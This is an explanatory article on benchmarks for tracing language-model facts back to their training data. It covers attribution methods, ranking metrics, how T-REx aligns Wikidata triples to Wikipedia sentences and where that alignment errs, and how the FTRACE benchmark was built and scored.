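# Fact-tracing benchmarks built from knowledge-base triples and corpus text

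## What is fact tracing, and what counts as a right answer?

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They did so because it is often hard to determine where a model's factual assertions come from and whether they are true. They tested training-data attribution (TDA) methods, which score training examples by their estimated effect on a model's output. To grade such methods, a researcher needs an answer key that lists the training passages that count as correct for each fact.

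Writing that key is harder than it sounds. Take a model that continues the words "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and suppose its training text contained these sentences:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.
- The trade fair opened in Warsaw on Monday.

Training on any sentence shifts the model's parameters a little, so other sentences may have contributed to the fact even though most people would say the birth sentence taught it. The trade-fair sentence may have made "Warsaw" more likely after "in", and the Nobel sentence may have changed how the model processes Curie's name. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and used a TDA method to pick the ten most influential sentences for each fact. About 66% of the picks named only one of the fact's two entities, and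 19% named both. Sentences that name only one are far more common, so these figures don't show whether the method erred or those sentences really helped.

### Stating a fact and causing a prediction

"Taught" can mean two things here. A passage *states* a fact if anyone who accepts the passage must accept the fact. A passage *causes* a prediction if retraining the model without that passage would make the prediction less likely. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how removing training data would change a model's predictions, for machine learning generally. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe the aim of attribution for language models in the same terms. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*,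 call stating "attribution" and causing "influence". "State" and "cause" are less ambiguous, because "attribution" also names the whole field.

A passage can do either without the other. Chang and colleagues give the case of a prompt asking for the native language of a man named Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The top passage that their method retrieved reports that he was born in Amsterdam. It does not state that he spoke Dutch, though it makes "Dutch" a sensible guess. In the other direction, a sentence may state a fact that the model already predicted with near certainty, in which case removing the sentence should change little. (Retraining experiments confirm that stating and causing come apart in practice.)

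Removing one example at a time gives odd results when many passages state the same fact. If forty articles mention Curie's birthplace, deleting one of them probably has no effect, so by this test none of the forty taught the model the fact. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and proposed a method called TracIn. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts something. Each training example gets credit for the fall in the query's loss that occurred while the model trained on that example. In the idealized version, the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall over training, so the forty articles would share the credit instead of each getting none.

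Benchmarks built on knowledge bases label whether a passage states a fact, rather than whether it caused the model's output. Akyürek and colleagues define the correct answers to a query as the training examples that express the same fact. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes factual attribution as tracing a fact to its supporting evidence. One reason for this choice is that software can match facts to sentences across millions of passages, whereas directly testing whether examples caused an output requires retraining the model once for each example. As a result, a method gets no credit for correctly finding a passage that influenced the model but does not state the fact.

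Pruthi and colleagues coined the word "proponent" for any example with a positive influence score, but later work also uses it for the entries in an answer key. Below, a *labelled proponent* is a training example that the benchmark marks as stating the fact, and a *retrieved example* is one that a method ranks highly.

### Triples and training

The answer keys start from triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, stores facts in roughly this form and gives every entity and relation an identifier. Marie Curie is Q7186, place of birth is P19 and Warsaw is Q270. The identifiers matter because text can refer to the same entity by different names. "Maria Skłodowska" and "Madame Curie" both refer to Q7186, but software that looks only for the string "Marie Curie" will miss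 them. Datasets such as T-REx match Wikidata triples to the Wikipedia sentences that appear to state them. To query a model, researchers put the subject into a template for the relation and leave the object for the model to fill in.

A language model learns by predicting pieces of text, called tokens. If it assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, its loss is $-\log p$, which is about 1.6 when $p$ is 0.2 and about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

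### Scoring by gradients

Suppose the model takes one training step on example $z$, with step size $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. To a first approximation, the loss on a query $q$ then falls by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this quantity up over $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i)$$

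where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $i$. If the gradients point the same way, training on $z$ also improved the prediction on $q$, and the score is positive. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the actual change in loss at each step. The checkpoints bring in a further approximation, since they rarely coincide with the moments at which the model trained on $z$.

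Influence functions aim at the removal question directly. Koh and Liang estimate how the trained parameters would change if $z$ had slightly less weight in training, and how that change would carry over to the query. Up to sign and scale, the score is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

With the sign as written here, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its answer, as Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) explain in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. The new term, $H$, is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret its inverse as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where a shift in the parameters would increase the loss on many of them, removing $z$ moves the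 model only slightly, so the formula gives a smaller score.

For a simple digit classifier, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the derivation assumes a convex loss and a model trained to its minimum, and large language models meet neither condition. The full Hessian is also impractically large, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Methods such as EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar differ largely in how they approximate it.

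A toy model with two parameters shows what the corrections do. The query's gradient is (3, 4), the birth sentence's is (0.6, 0.8), and a long page listing Polish cities has gradient (20, 0).

| Score | Birth sentence | Long page |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| Cosine (unit-normalized) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Dot product with $H$ = diag(100, 1) | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The raw dot product ranks the long page first only because its gradient is large. Unit normalization divides each gradient by its length, so only the angle between gradients affects the score. The Hessian correction gives the same ranking as unit normalization, but it does so by dividing the first coordinate by 100, because the training loss curves steeply in that direction in this example.

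Both corrections help on real data, but normalization helps more. Chang and colleagues ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences using an 8-billion-parameter model. Plain dot products gave a mean reciprocal rank (a score from 0 to 1, explained below) of 0.064. Normalization raised it to 0.266, and adding a Hessian approximation raised it to 0.290. Their full method, TrackStar, reached 0.365, partly by damping the gradient components that all queries share because of their common templates. Jiao and colleagues also found cosine scores generally steadier than dot products, although the gap varied widely. Cosine reached 0.970 against 0.303 for dot products on one 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.839 against 0.786 on a smaller one. Normalization can also favor very short texts. In the Wikipedia experiment of Sindlinger and colleagues, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were verbless fragments such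 as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which they attribute to normalization giving a single mention too much weight in a very short text.

All of these scores share a weakness called saturation. The gradient of $-\log p$ contains the factor $(1-p)$, so it shrinks as the model's probability $p$ for the answer approaches 1. Once the model predicts a fact almost perfectly, the gradient carries hardly any signal about where the fact came from.

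### Scoring by embeddings and by words

Embedding methods measure how similar a training example is to the query, not how training on it affected the model. A researcher runs both texts through a model, averages the internal activations at some layer into one vector per text, and scores the pair by the cosine between the vectors. Akyürek and colleagues used the activations of the model under study. Chang and colleagues instead used Gecko, a separate model built for text search, so their embedding scores show which passages resemble the query but don't depend on the model under study.

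BM25, a standard search formula, never consults a language model at all. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the query:

$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\times\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages, $N_t$ the number that contain word $t$, $f(z,t)$ the count of $t$ in passage $z$, and $L(z)$ the passage's length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rewards repetition with diminishing returns: with $k_1$ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence counts 1, two count 1.43, and no number of repeats reaches 2.5. The constant $b$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes long passages. (Akyürek and colleagues used a variant, BM25+, which adds a constant to the fraction.)

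The query in their benchmark includes the answer word. Suppose that, out of a million sentences, "Curie" occurs in 100, "Marie" and "Warsaw" in 1,000 each, and "born" in 100,000. Using natural logarithms, and ignoring length and the words "was" and "in", the birth sentence scores 25.3, the Nobel sentence 16.1 and the trade-fair sentence 6.9, which is the order a human reader would choose. But "Marie Curie visited the Warsaw hospital where a cousin was born" also scores 25.3, though it does not state the fact. Such a sentence is a distractor, an example that resembles the query without answering it.

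### Grading a ranked list

Whatever the method, its output is a ranking of the candidate pool, the set of training examples it must order for a query. Say the benchmark labels four sentences as stating Curie's birthplace, and a method returns this top five:

| Rank | Retrieved example | Labelled proponent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trade fair opened in Warsaw on Monday. | No |
| 2 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Yes |
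| 3 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | No |
| 4 | Born in Warsaw, Curie moved to Paris in 1891. | Yes |
| 5 | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | No |

Precision@5 is the share of the top five sentences that are labelled proponents, here 2/5 or 0.4. Recall@5 is the share of all labelled proponents that appear in the top five, here 2/4 or 0.5. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first labelled proponent, here 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over queries, so if a second query had a labelled proponent in first place, the MRR over the pair would be (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. MRR depends only on the first labelled proponent for each query, so a method that finds just one can score as high as a method that finds them all.

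Recall can mislead in a different way. If a fact has $n$ labelled proponents and $n$ exceeds $k$, Recall@k cannot exceed $k/n$. On a set of invented facts, Akyürek and colleagues report that TracIn reached a precision of 99.5% in the top ten but a Recall@10 of only 8.02%, because there were far more than ten correct answers. Together, these figures imply about 124 labelled proponents per query, roughly twice the average of 62 that the paper gives for the dataset. The highest possible Recall@10 is about 8% with 124 proponents and 16% with 62.

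Researchers also define Recall@k in different ways. Chang and colleagues count the share of *facts* for which at least one correct passage appears in the top ten. By that rule, the list above scores 1 instead of 0.5. TracIn's recall on the invented facts would rise from 8% to 100%, because it ranked a labelled proponent first for every query (an MRR of 100%). Yu and colleagues avoid the ceiling by setting the cutoff for each fact to its number of labelled documents, so a perfect ranking always scores 1. Comparing recall figures from different papers therefore requires checking which definition applies and how many labelled proponents each fact has.

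## How does T-REx match Wikidata facts to Wikipedia sentences?

*T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) paired Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences to train systems that extract facts from text or turn facts into text. Akyürek and colleagues later used the pairs as an answer key for fact tracing, so any matching errors carry over into the grading. Software produced all of the roughly 11 million pairs, using a shortcut called distant supervision.

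### Distant supervision

People once had to label sentences by hand to teach a program to recognize statements of, say, birthplace. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used a knowledge base to label sentences instead. They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a database similar to Wikidata, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that named both entities of a fact. They assumed that any such sentence might express the fact, which gave them training examples for 102 relations.

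Mintz and colleagues also gave an example where the assumption fails. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, and the sentence "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" names both places, but a reader could not learn from it that Nantes is in France. Such sentences did little harm to their classifier, which combined evidence from many sentences and could give an unhelpful one little weight. But if an answer key lists the Nantes sentence as correct, a method that rightly ranks it low loses points.

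Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often a sentence that names both entities of a Freebase fact fails to state the relation between them. They checked 100 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 from the New York Times for each of three relations. On Wikipedia, the error rate was 20% for nationality, 20% for place of birth and 10% for location. (These average 17%, although the paper's text says 13%.) The rates for the newspaper were 38%, 35% and 20%. Riedel and colleagues explain that a news report often mentions a person and their country because something happened there, whereas a Wikipedia article is written to describe its subject. Wikipedia is therefore a favorable source for this kind of matching, and the error rate would probably be higher on general web text.

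### Preparing the text

Elsahar and colleagues took their text from DBpedia Abstracts, a collection of 4.6 million introductions to English Wikipedia articles. Their facts came from a Wikidata download with 144 million triples. The T-REx website prints the abstract for Andorra along with some of its annotations, so that abstract can serve as an example throughout. Three of its eleven sentences matter here:

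- The opening sentence gives the country's name in Catalan and describes it as "bordered by Spain and France".
- A later one begins "Its capital Andorra la Vella is the highest capital city in Europe".
- Another begins "The official language is Catalan".

The software prepares each abstract in five steps.

1. **Splitting.** It divides the text into sentences and words and records where each starts and ends. This already goes wrong for Andorra. The second "sentence" runs from character 352 to character 383, which covers only "Created under a charter in A.D." The splitter mistook the full stop of the abbreviation for the end of the sentence.
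2. **Entity linking.** A program called DBpedia Spotlight finds names and gives each an identifier. "Andorra" becomes Q228, "Spain" becomes Q29 and "Catalan" becomes Q7026.
3. **Dates.** A second program, SUTime, finds dates and converts them to a standard format, so that "18 April 1904" matches the same date in Wikidata.
4. **Relation phrases.** The software looks for the name of any Wikidata relation, or one of its listed alternatives. It links "bordered by" to P47, the relation "shares border with".
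5. **Pronouns.** Stanford CoreNLP, a set of language-processing tools, works out what pronouns refer to. An added rule lists the pronouns that suit each entity, based on properties such as gender, and links a matching pronoun to the subject of the article. In the sentence about the capital, "Its" should therefore count as a mention of Andorra.

### The three aligners

The next step decides which triples belong to which sentence. Elsahar and colleagues wrote three programs for this, called aligners, and ran all of them. Let $E$ be the set of entities that the software linked in a sentence, $C$ the entities it reached through pronouns, $P$ the relations whose phrases it found, and $d$ the entity that the article is about. Each aligner attaches a Wikidata triple $(s, r, o)$ to the sentence under a different condition:

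| Aligner | Condition |
|---|---|
| AllEnt | $s$ and $o$ are both in $E \cup C$ |
| SPO | $s$ and $o$ are both in $E$, and $r$ is in $P$ |
| NoSub | $s = d$ and $o$ is in $E$, or $o = d$ and $s$ is in $E$ |

AllEnt ("all entities") is standard distant supervision extended to pronouns. SPO ("subject, predicate, object") also requires a phrase for the relation. NoSub ("no subject") doesn't require the sentence to mention the article's subject. Wikipedia introductions tend to name their subject once and then leave it implicit, so NoSub treats every sentence in the abstract as about that subject.

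The table below applies these conditions to the Andorra abstract. The website's records show that SPO attached the border with Spain to the opening sentence and that NoSub attached Catalan to the same sentence. The other entries follow from the definitions, assuming the software linked every name.

| Sentence | Triple | NoSub | AllEnt | SPO | Does the sentence state it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
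| Opening | (Andorra, shares border with, Spain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opening | (Andorra, official language, Catalan) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opening | (Spain, shares border with, France) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capital | (Andorra, capital, Andorra la Vella) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language | (Andorra, official language, Catalan) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The language sentence states the fact plainly, but only NoSub matches it to the triple, because the sentence contains neither the word "Andorra" nor a pronoun. However, NoSub also attaches the same triple to the opening sentence, where "Catalan" only indicates which language a name is in. A reader of that sentence might guess that Catalan is spoken in Andorra, but could not conclude that it is the official language.

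The match for the border between Spain and France is wrong for a different reason. The triple is true, and both countries appear in the opening sentence, but the sentence only says that each of them borders Andorra. AllEnt attaches the triple because it considers every pair of entities. SPO makes the same mistake because "bordered by" meets its extra requirement, and SPO doesn't check which entities the phrase connects.

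Elsahar and colleagues illustrate AllEnt's errors with a short paragraph about David Bowie, which says that he was born in London and names his parents. AllEnt wrongly labels the text as stating where his mother died and that his parents divorced. In the same illustration, SPO matches the facts about who Bowie's parents were to a sentence that refers to him only as "he" and "his". The formula for SPO excludes pronouns, so it would not allow this match. If the software follows the illustration instead, SPO would also find the fact about Andorra's capital.

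### How large and how accurate it is

Elsahar and colleagues report results separately for each aligner. They define accuracy as the share of sampled alignments that a majority of crowd workers accepted.

| Aligner | Alignments | Abstracts | Relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllEnt | 11.1 million | 3.09 million | 633 | 88.0% |
| NoSub | 5.2 million | 2.85 million | 642 | 97.8% |
| SPO | 1.2 million | 0.79 million | 336 | 95.7% |

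Descriptions of T-REx often combine the best figures from different aligners. The 11 million alignments and 3.09 million abstracts are from AllEnt, while the 642 relations and 97.8% accuracy are from NoSub. The T-REx paper's own conclusion gives 97.8% as the accuracy for the whole sample of 2,600 alignments. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduce LAMA, a test of which facts language models know. They warn that the T-REx alignment "can be noisy" and then cite 97.8% as reassurance. If the sample is representative, about 1.3 million of AllEnt's alignments are wrong, compared with about 110,000 of NoSub's. Anyone who uses T-REx should therefore check which aligner produced a label, which each record names.

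Wrong alignments have little effect on LAMA, which uses 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. Its correct answers come from Wikidata, and the matched sentences only serve as input to a fact-extraction program that Petroni and colleagues compare with the language models. Wrong alignments matter more in fact tracing, where the matched sentences are the correct answers.

Elsahar and colleagues put T-REx at 6.2 million sentences, which is only two per abstract. Since the Andorra abstract alone has eleven, this figure probably covers only sentences with at least one attached triple. The version of Wikidata used is also uncertain. The paper links to a download from May 2017, but the instructions that accompany the T-REx code specify one from August 2016. According to those instructions, the download omits statements with qualifiers, which are extra details such as the dates of a marriage.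 Rebuilding the dataset from the wrong download could therefore give a different set of facts.

### What the crowd workers checked

To measure accuracy, Elsahar and colleagues drew 2,600 alignments from 700 abstracts and had at least five workers judge each alignment. Workers were to accept a triple only if the text stated it explicitly. In the paper's example, a worker who reads "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" should not accept that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. One question in four was a test with a known answer, and workers who scored below 80% on these tests could not continue.

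Accuracy varied greatly by relation. All three aligners got essentially every date of birth right, but AllEnt scored 75% for spouses, 40% for capitals and only 14% for shared borders. These low scores are to be expected, because AllEnt pairs every entity in a sentence with every other. When a text lists several neighboring countries, many of the pairs do share a border, but the text doesn't state this for most of them. SPO scored 100% for both capitals and borders, even though its definition permits the error about Spain and France. The paper does not report how many border triples the sample contained, so such errors may just be rare. NoSub avoids these pairs because one of the entities must be the subject of the article.

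There are two reasons to think even these figures are too favorable for fact tracing. First, the workers judged whether the *abstract* stated the fact, not whether the matched sentence did. NoSub's link between Catalan and the opening sentence about Andorra would pass, because a later sentence gives the official language. This hardly matters for training a system on whole paragraphs, but a benchmark that labels single sentences would wrongly count the opening sentence as a correct answer. The 97.8% figure does not account for such mistakes.

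Second, the workers were sometimes lenient. In 2018 Hady Elsahar, the first author, posted a file of crowd votes that apparently comes from this evaluation. One abstract says that the actor Max Riemelt was born in "East Berlin, East Germany". Three of five workers accepted that East Berlin was the capital of East Germany, which is the kind of inference the Dublin example forbids. Another abstract says that the architect Giuseppe Terragni's most famous building is in Como, and three of five workers accepted Como as his place of death. Both triples counted as correct. In other cases the vote worked as intended. For example, workers rejected the claim that the economist Richard Tol studied at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, since the text only says that he is a professor there. These cases are a reason to trust narrow majorities less, though they are too few to show how much leniency raised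 the overall figure.

The evaluation also measures only precision, the share of attached triples that are correct. Workers voted on triples that the software had attached, and didn't look for facts in the text that it had missed. If an abstract states ten Wikidata facts and the aligner correctly attaches just one, its precision is 100% even though it missed nine. The 97.8% figure therefore doesn't show how many labels are missing. When the labels are used as an answer key, a method gets no credit for retrieving a sentence that states the fact but was never labelled.

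### What later datasets changed

*KILT* (2020), a collection of tests for systems that look up knowledge in Wikipedia, changed how T-REx represents a correct answer. A system receives a subject and a relation and must supply the object. *KILT* lists every object it accepts, each with a supporting passage, so both Spain and France would be correct for a country that borders Andorra. But *KILT* uses the sentences that T-REx aligned as the supporting passages, so any wrong match left in the data still counts as evidence. Reported sizes for *KILT* differ. *KGI* (2022), which describes a system tested on *KILT*, gives 2.3 million instances for the T-REx part alone, whereas a 2026 comparison by the FactNet dataset team lists all of *KILT* at 44,000.

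REBEL, which Huguet Cabot and Navigli built in 2021, addresses the wrong matches directly. Like T-REx, it pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences, but it identifies entities through the links in Wikipedia articles and then filters the pairs with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports the truth of another. *WEBIE* (Whitehouse, Vania and colleagues, 2023), which applies a similar filter to web pages, reports that REBEL has 10.3 million triples, 3.06 million sentences and 1,146 relations.

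The filter in *WEBIE* uses a template to turn each triple into a sentence, such as "The official language of Andorra is Catalan." The entailment model estimates the probability that this sentence follows from the original text, and the filter discards the triple if the probability is 0.7 or lower. A good model should reject the opening sentence about Andorra and accept the one about its official language.

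On web text, Whitehouse and colleagues obtained 4.8 million triples by distant supervision, and the filter kept 2.1 million of them (44%). Crowd workers then checked about 21,000 triples and accepted 92.1%, so roughly one in thirteen was still wrong after filtering, even though workers could accept facts that the sentence only implied. The check did not measure how many good matches the filter removed. The filter also cannot recover statements that the original matching missed, because it only removes pairs.

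Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) built FactNet, the most recent of these datasets, from Wikipedia editions in 316 languages. They criticize T-REx for producing false matches in sentences with several entities, which agrees with AllEnt's low scores for capitals and borders. They also criticize it for depending on old software to divide text into sentences and words. If someone processes the same text with newer tools, the positions shift and the labels may point to the wrong place. In the Andorra abstract, for example, a better splitter would not stop at "A.D.", so the number of every later sentence would change, and a label stored under the old number would land on a different sentence. But T-REx also stores the full text and the character positions of its sentences, so the labels remain usable as long as researchers work from the stored text instead of splitting it again.

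FactNet addresses the second problem by recording the exact version of each Wikipedia page and the position of the evidence within it. Shen and colleagues relocated the exact passage for 99.63% of a sample of one million items. FactNet differs less from T-REx on the first problem, because it still relies on distant supervision. For each fact, it searches the subject's own Wikipedia page for the known value, much as NoSub does, and does not check that the text expresses the relation. It does record how it found each match. Human reviewers judged 97.3% of matches correct when the page linked to the object, but only 80.8% for the weakest type of match.

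NoSub's precision of 97.8% is higher than FactNet's overall 92.1%, but this doesn't show that T-REx is more accurate, because FactNet's reviewers judged individual pieces of evidence while the T-REx workers judged whole abstracts. Shen and colleagues also estimated that their matching has a false-negative rate of 24%. The most common cause was that the page expressed the fact in different words. Elsahar and colleagues did not estimate what T-REx misses.

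## How did FTRACE turn those matched sentences into a test?

A matched sentence shows where Wikipedia states a fact, but a model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Akyürek and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a method they call "novel fact injection". They look for facts that a pretrained model gets wrong, fine-tune the model on sentences that state those facts, and test it on the ones it then gets right. The added sentences are the most likely source of what the model learned, so they can serve as the answer key. The resulting benchmark, FTRACE, has a part with real facts, FTRACE-TREx, and a part with invented ones, FTRACE-Synth.

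### From a triple to a labelled example

FTRACE-TREx takes its queries from LAMA. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, such as "… works for …" for a person's employer. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, because longer answers would have required extra decisions about how a model generates text.

Take the triple (Mishal Husain, employer, BBC), about a British broadcaster. The query is "Mishal Husain works for ___" and the answer is "BBC". One of the T-REx sentences that carry this triple is about the television contest *Star Spell*. FTRACE hides one entity of a triple at a time, which turns the sentence into several fill-in-the-blank examples:

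| Hidden entity | Training input (shortened) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Object | In late 2005, the ___ broadcast Star Spell … Mishal Husain took over … as word pronouncer. | BBC |
| Subject | In late 2005, the BBC broadcast Star Spell … ___ took over … as word pronouncer. | Mishal Husain |

Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the target from the input. Both examples count as labelled proponents of the query, as do examples from the same sentence that hide an entity from a different triple. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (answer: piano), one labelled example hides "composer" and leaves both "Kenneth Leighton" and "piano" visible.

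FTRACE matches queries to training sentences by identifiers instead of words. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* includes the query "Paul Ehrlich used to work in ___", whose record gives Q57089 for Ehrlich, P937 for the relation and Q1794 for the answer, Frankfurt. Each training record lists the triples that T-REx attached to its sentence, and any record that lists the same triple is labelled a proponent of the query.

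A method scores each masked example separately, but the benchmark ranks sentences, giving each one the highest score among its maskings. If a method gave the *Star Spell* sentence 0.12 with "BBC" hidden and 0.31 with "Mishal Husain" hidden, the sentence would score 0.31. Akyürek and colleagues chose this rule because a user wants to find the right sentence, whichever word was masked. The rule also prevents one sentence from taking several places in the ranking. BM25's top three examples for the Leighton query were all maskings of the same sentence. A possible side effect is that sentences with many triples have more chances to get a high score.

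The *Star Spell* sentence also shows how loose the labels can be. It mentions that Husain took part in a BBC program, which makes the BBC a good guess for her employer but doesn't prove she worked there. The labelled sentence for Leighton says that he *wrote* a piece for piano, not that he played the instrument. Akyürek and colleagues print retrieved examples for only these two real facts.

The sample training record on the dataset card has the same defect. Its sentence explains that the name "Austroasiatic" comes from the Latin words for "south" and "Asia". The attached triples, (South Asia, part of, Asia) and (South Asia, continent, Asia), are true, but the sentence does not state them. The NoSub aligner could not have produced these triples because neither South Asia nor Asia is the subject of the article. SPO could not have produced them either, because it requires a phrase for the relation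 and the sentence has none for either one. That leaves AllEnt, the least accurate aligner, so NoSub's 97.8% is the wrong accuracy figure for at least some of FTRACE's labels.

### How large it is

Akyürek and colleagues give these sizes for FTRACE-TREx:

| | Training examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,560,453 | 31,479 |
| Distinct facts | 552,381 | 31,479 |
| Relations | 488 | 41 |
| Distinct subjects | 310,197 | 29,464 |
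| Distinct objects | 49,166 | 2,266 |

The caption of the same table gives smaller figures, 1 million examples and 27,000 queries. The released files match the table, so the caption may describe an earlier version. The paper also reports about 448,000 T-REx sentences, whereas Yu and colleagues counted 484,408 when they used the dataset in 2026. The number of facts per example differs too, at 8.28 in the table and three in the text. This may be because sentences with many facts produce many maskings, which makes an average over examples higher than an average over sentences.

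Only about 6% of the facts in the training examples have a query. The others are background that the model learns at the same time.

Each query has 83 labelled proponents on average, but this counts each masked version of a sentence separately. With about 3.2 maskings per sentence, 83 proponents correspond to roughly 26 sentences. The number also varies widely between facts. Yu and colleagues drew 50 facts that their model had learned in fine-tuning, and these had 11,522 labelled proponents, or about 230 per fact.

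### Saturation and the facts learned in fine-tuning

The model under study was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters. It had already trained on a web corpus that, according to Akyürek and colleagues, includes all of Wikipedia, so it had probably seen most of the T-REx sentences. Before fine-tuning, its top three predictions included the correct answer for 24.3% of the queries. After 60,000 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy was 47.4%.

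Facts that the model already knew make a poor test because of saturation. Suppose the model gives "BBC" a probability of 0.99 before fine-tuning. The loss is then about 0.01, so TracIn has almost no drop in loss to attribute to the training examples. If fine-tuning instead raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.9, the loss drops by about 2.9.

Part of this problem is numerical. For a one-token answer, the factor $(1-p)$ scales the whole gradient equally, so unit normalization cancels it exactly. But normalization cannot correct for the model having already learned the fact in pretraining. In that case, training on the T-REx sentences may have added nothing new, and a method that ranks them low may be correct.

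FTRACE tests methods only on facts the model learned in fine-tuning. A query qualifies if the correct answer was outside the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. This is stricter than only requiring the top prediction to change from wrong to right. For example, it excludes an answer that moved from second place to first, because the model was already close to giving it.

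The filter can't guarantee that the model learned a fact during fine-tuning. BERT-large, an older model that Petroni and colleagues tested on LAMA, ranked the correct answer first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts but in the top ten for around 60%. So a model can hold a good deal of information about an answer without ranking it in the top three. Petroni and colleagues also found that a different template sometimes gets better answers for the same relation, so they treat LAMA scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model. mT5 may already have stored some of the facts in the filtered set but been unable to produce them in response to that wording. Fine-tuning on 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples would help it produce those facts even if no example taught them.

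Filtering also skews the test towards facts that Wikipedia states less often. Akyürek and colleagues found that facts learned during pretraining had 2.5 times as many labelled proponents as facts learned in fine-tuning, presumably because a model learns often-repeated facts first.

### What the methods scored in 2022

Scoring all 1.56 million examples with gradients was too slow, so every method ranked a reduced candidate pool. Even then, TracIn needed about 15 minutes per query on graphics processors working in parallel. The results are averages over three random draws of 200 queries from the filtered set, with MRR and recall in percent:

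| Method | MRR, fine-tuning checkpoints | MRR, pretraining checkpoints | Recall@10, fine-tuning | Recall@10, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 48.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Embeddings | 64.3 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 54.9 |
| TracIn + embeddings | 58.5 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 61.6 |

BM25, which needs no checkpoint, scored an MRR of 77.6 and a Recall@10 of 60.9. A baseline that picks examples with the same target as the query scored an MRR of 14.5 and a Recall@10 of 10.3, so the other methods did more than match the answer word.

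BM25 put a labelled sentence near the top more reliably than any method that examined the model. The comparison favoured those methods, since Akyürek and colleagues report their best combination of layers but ran BM25 with default settings. Adding the TracIn and embedding scores together gives a Recall@10 of 61.7, slightly above BM25, although the paper's text describes BM25 as ahead on both measures. The combination found about as many labelled sentences in its top ten as BM25 but was less likely to rank one first.

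These recall figures also show that the labels are spread unevenly. If every fact in the filtered set had 26 labelled sentences, Recall@10 could not have exceeded 38%, so many of the tested facts must have far fewer.

For the Husain query, all three methods ranked the *Star Spell* sentence first, so each scored a perfect reciprocal rank. Next, TracIn retrieved sentences about the Pakistani physicist Tasneem Zehra Husain and a man named Husain who was born in Sarawak. The embedding method retrieved a description of a BBC sitcom. BM25 retrieved a sentence about a man who works for the BBC, which matches the relation and employer but not the person.

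Surprisingly, TracIn did better with pretraining checkpoints than with fine-tuning ones, even though the test covers only facts learned in fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that saturation may have weakened the signal, and that mT5 had seen so many similar sentences in pretraining that each labelled one contributed little. But saturation does not explain a result in their appendix, where TracIn was tested on facts learned during pretraining and reached an MRR of 64.2 with fine-tuning checkpoints but only 54.5 with pretraining ones. The model already knew these facts when fine-tuning began, so saturation should have made the fine-tuning checkpoints worse. In both experiments, TracIn did better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did not learn the facts.

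The pretraining checkpoints come from steps 5,100 to 15,300, before the model had trained on any of the masked examples, although its web corpus may have included the same sentences. These scores therefore can't measure how each example changed the loss during training. They measure how similarly a query and an example would change the parameters of a partly trained model.

### Which settings mattered

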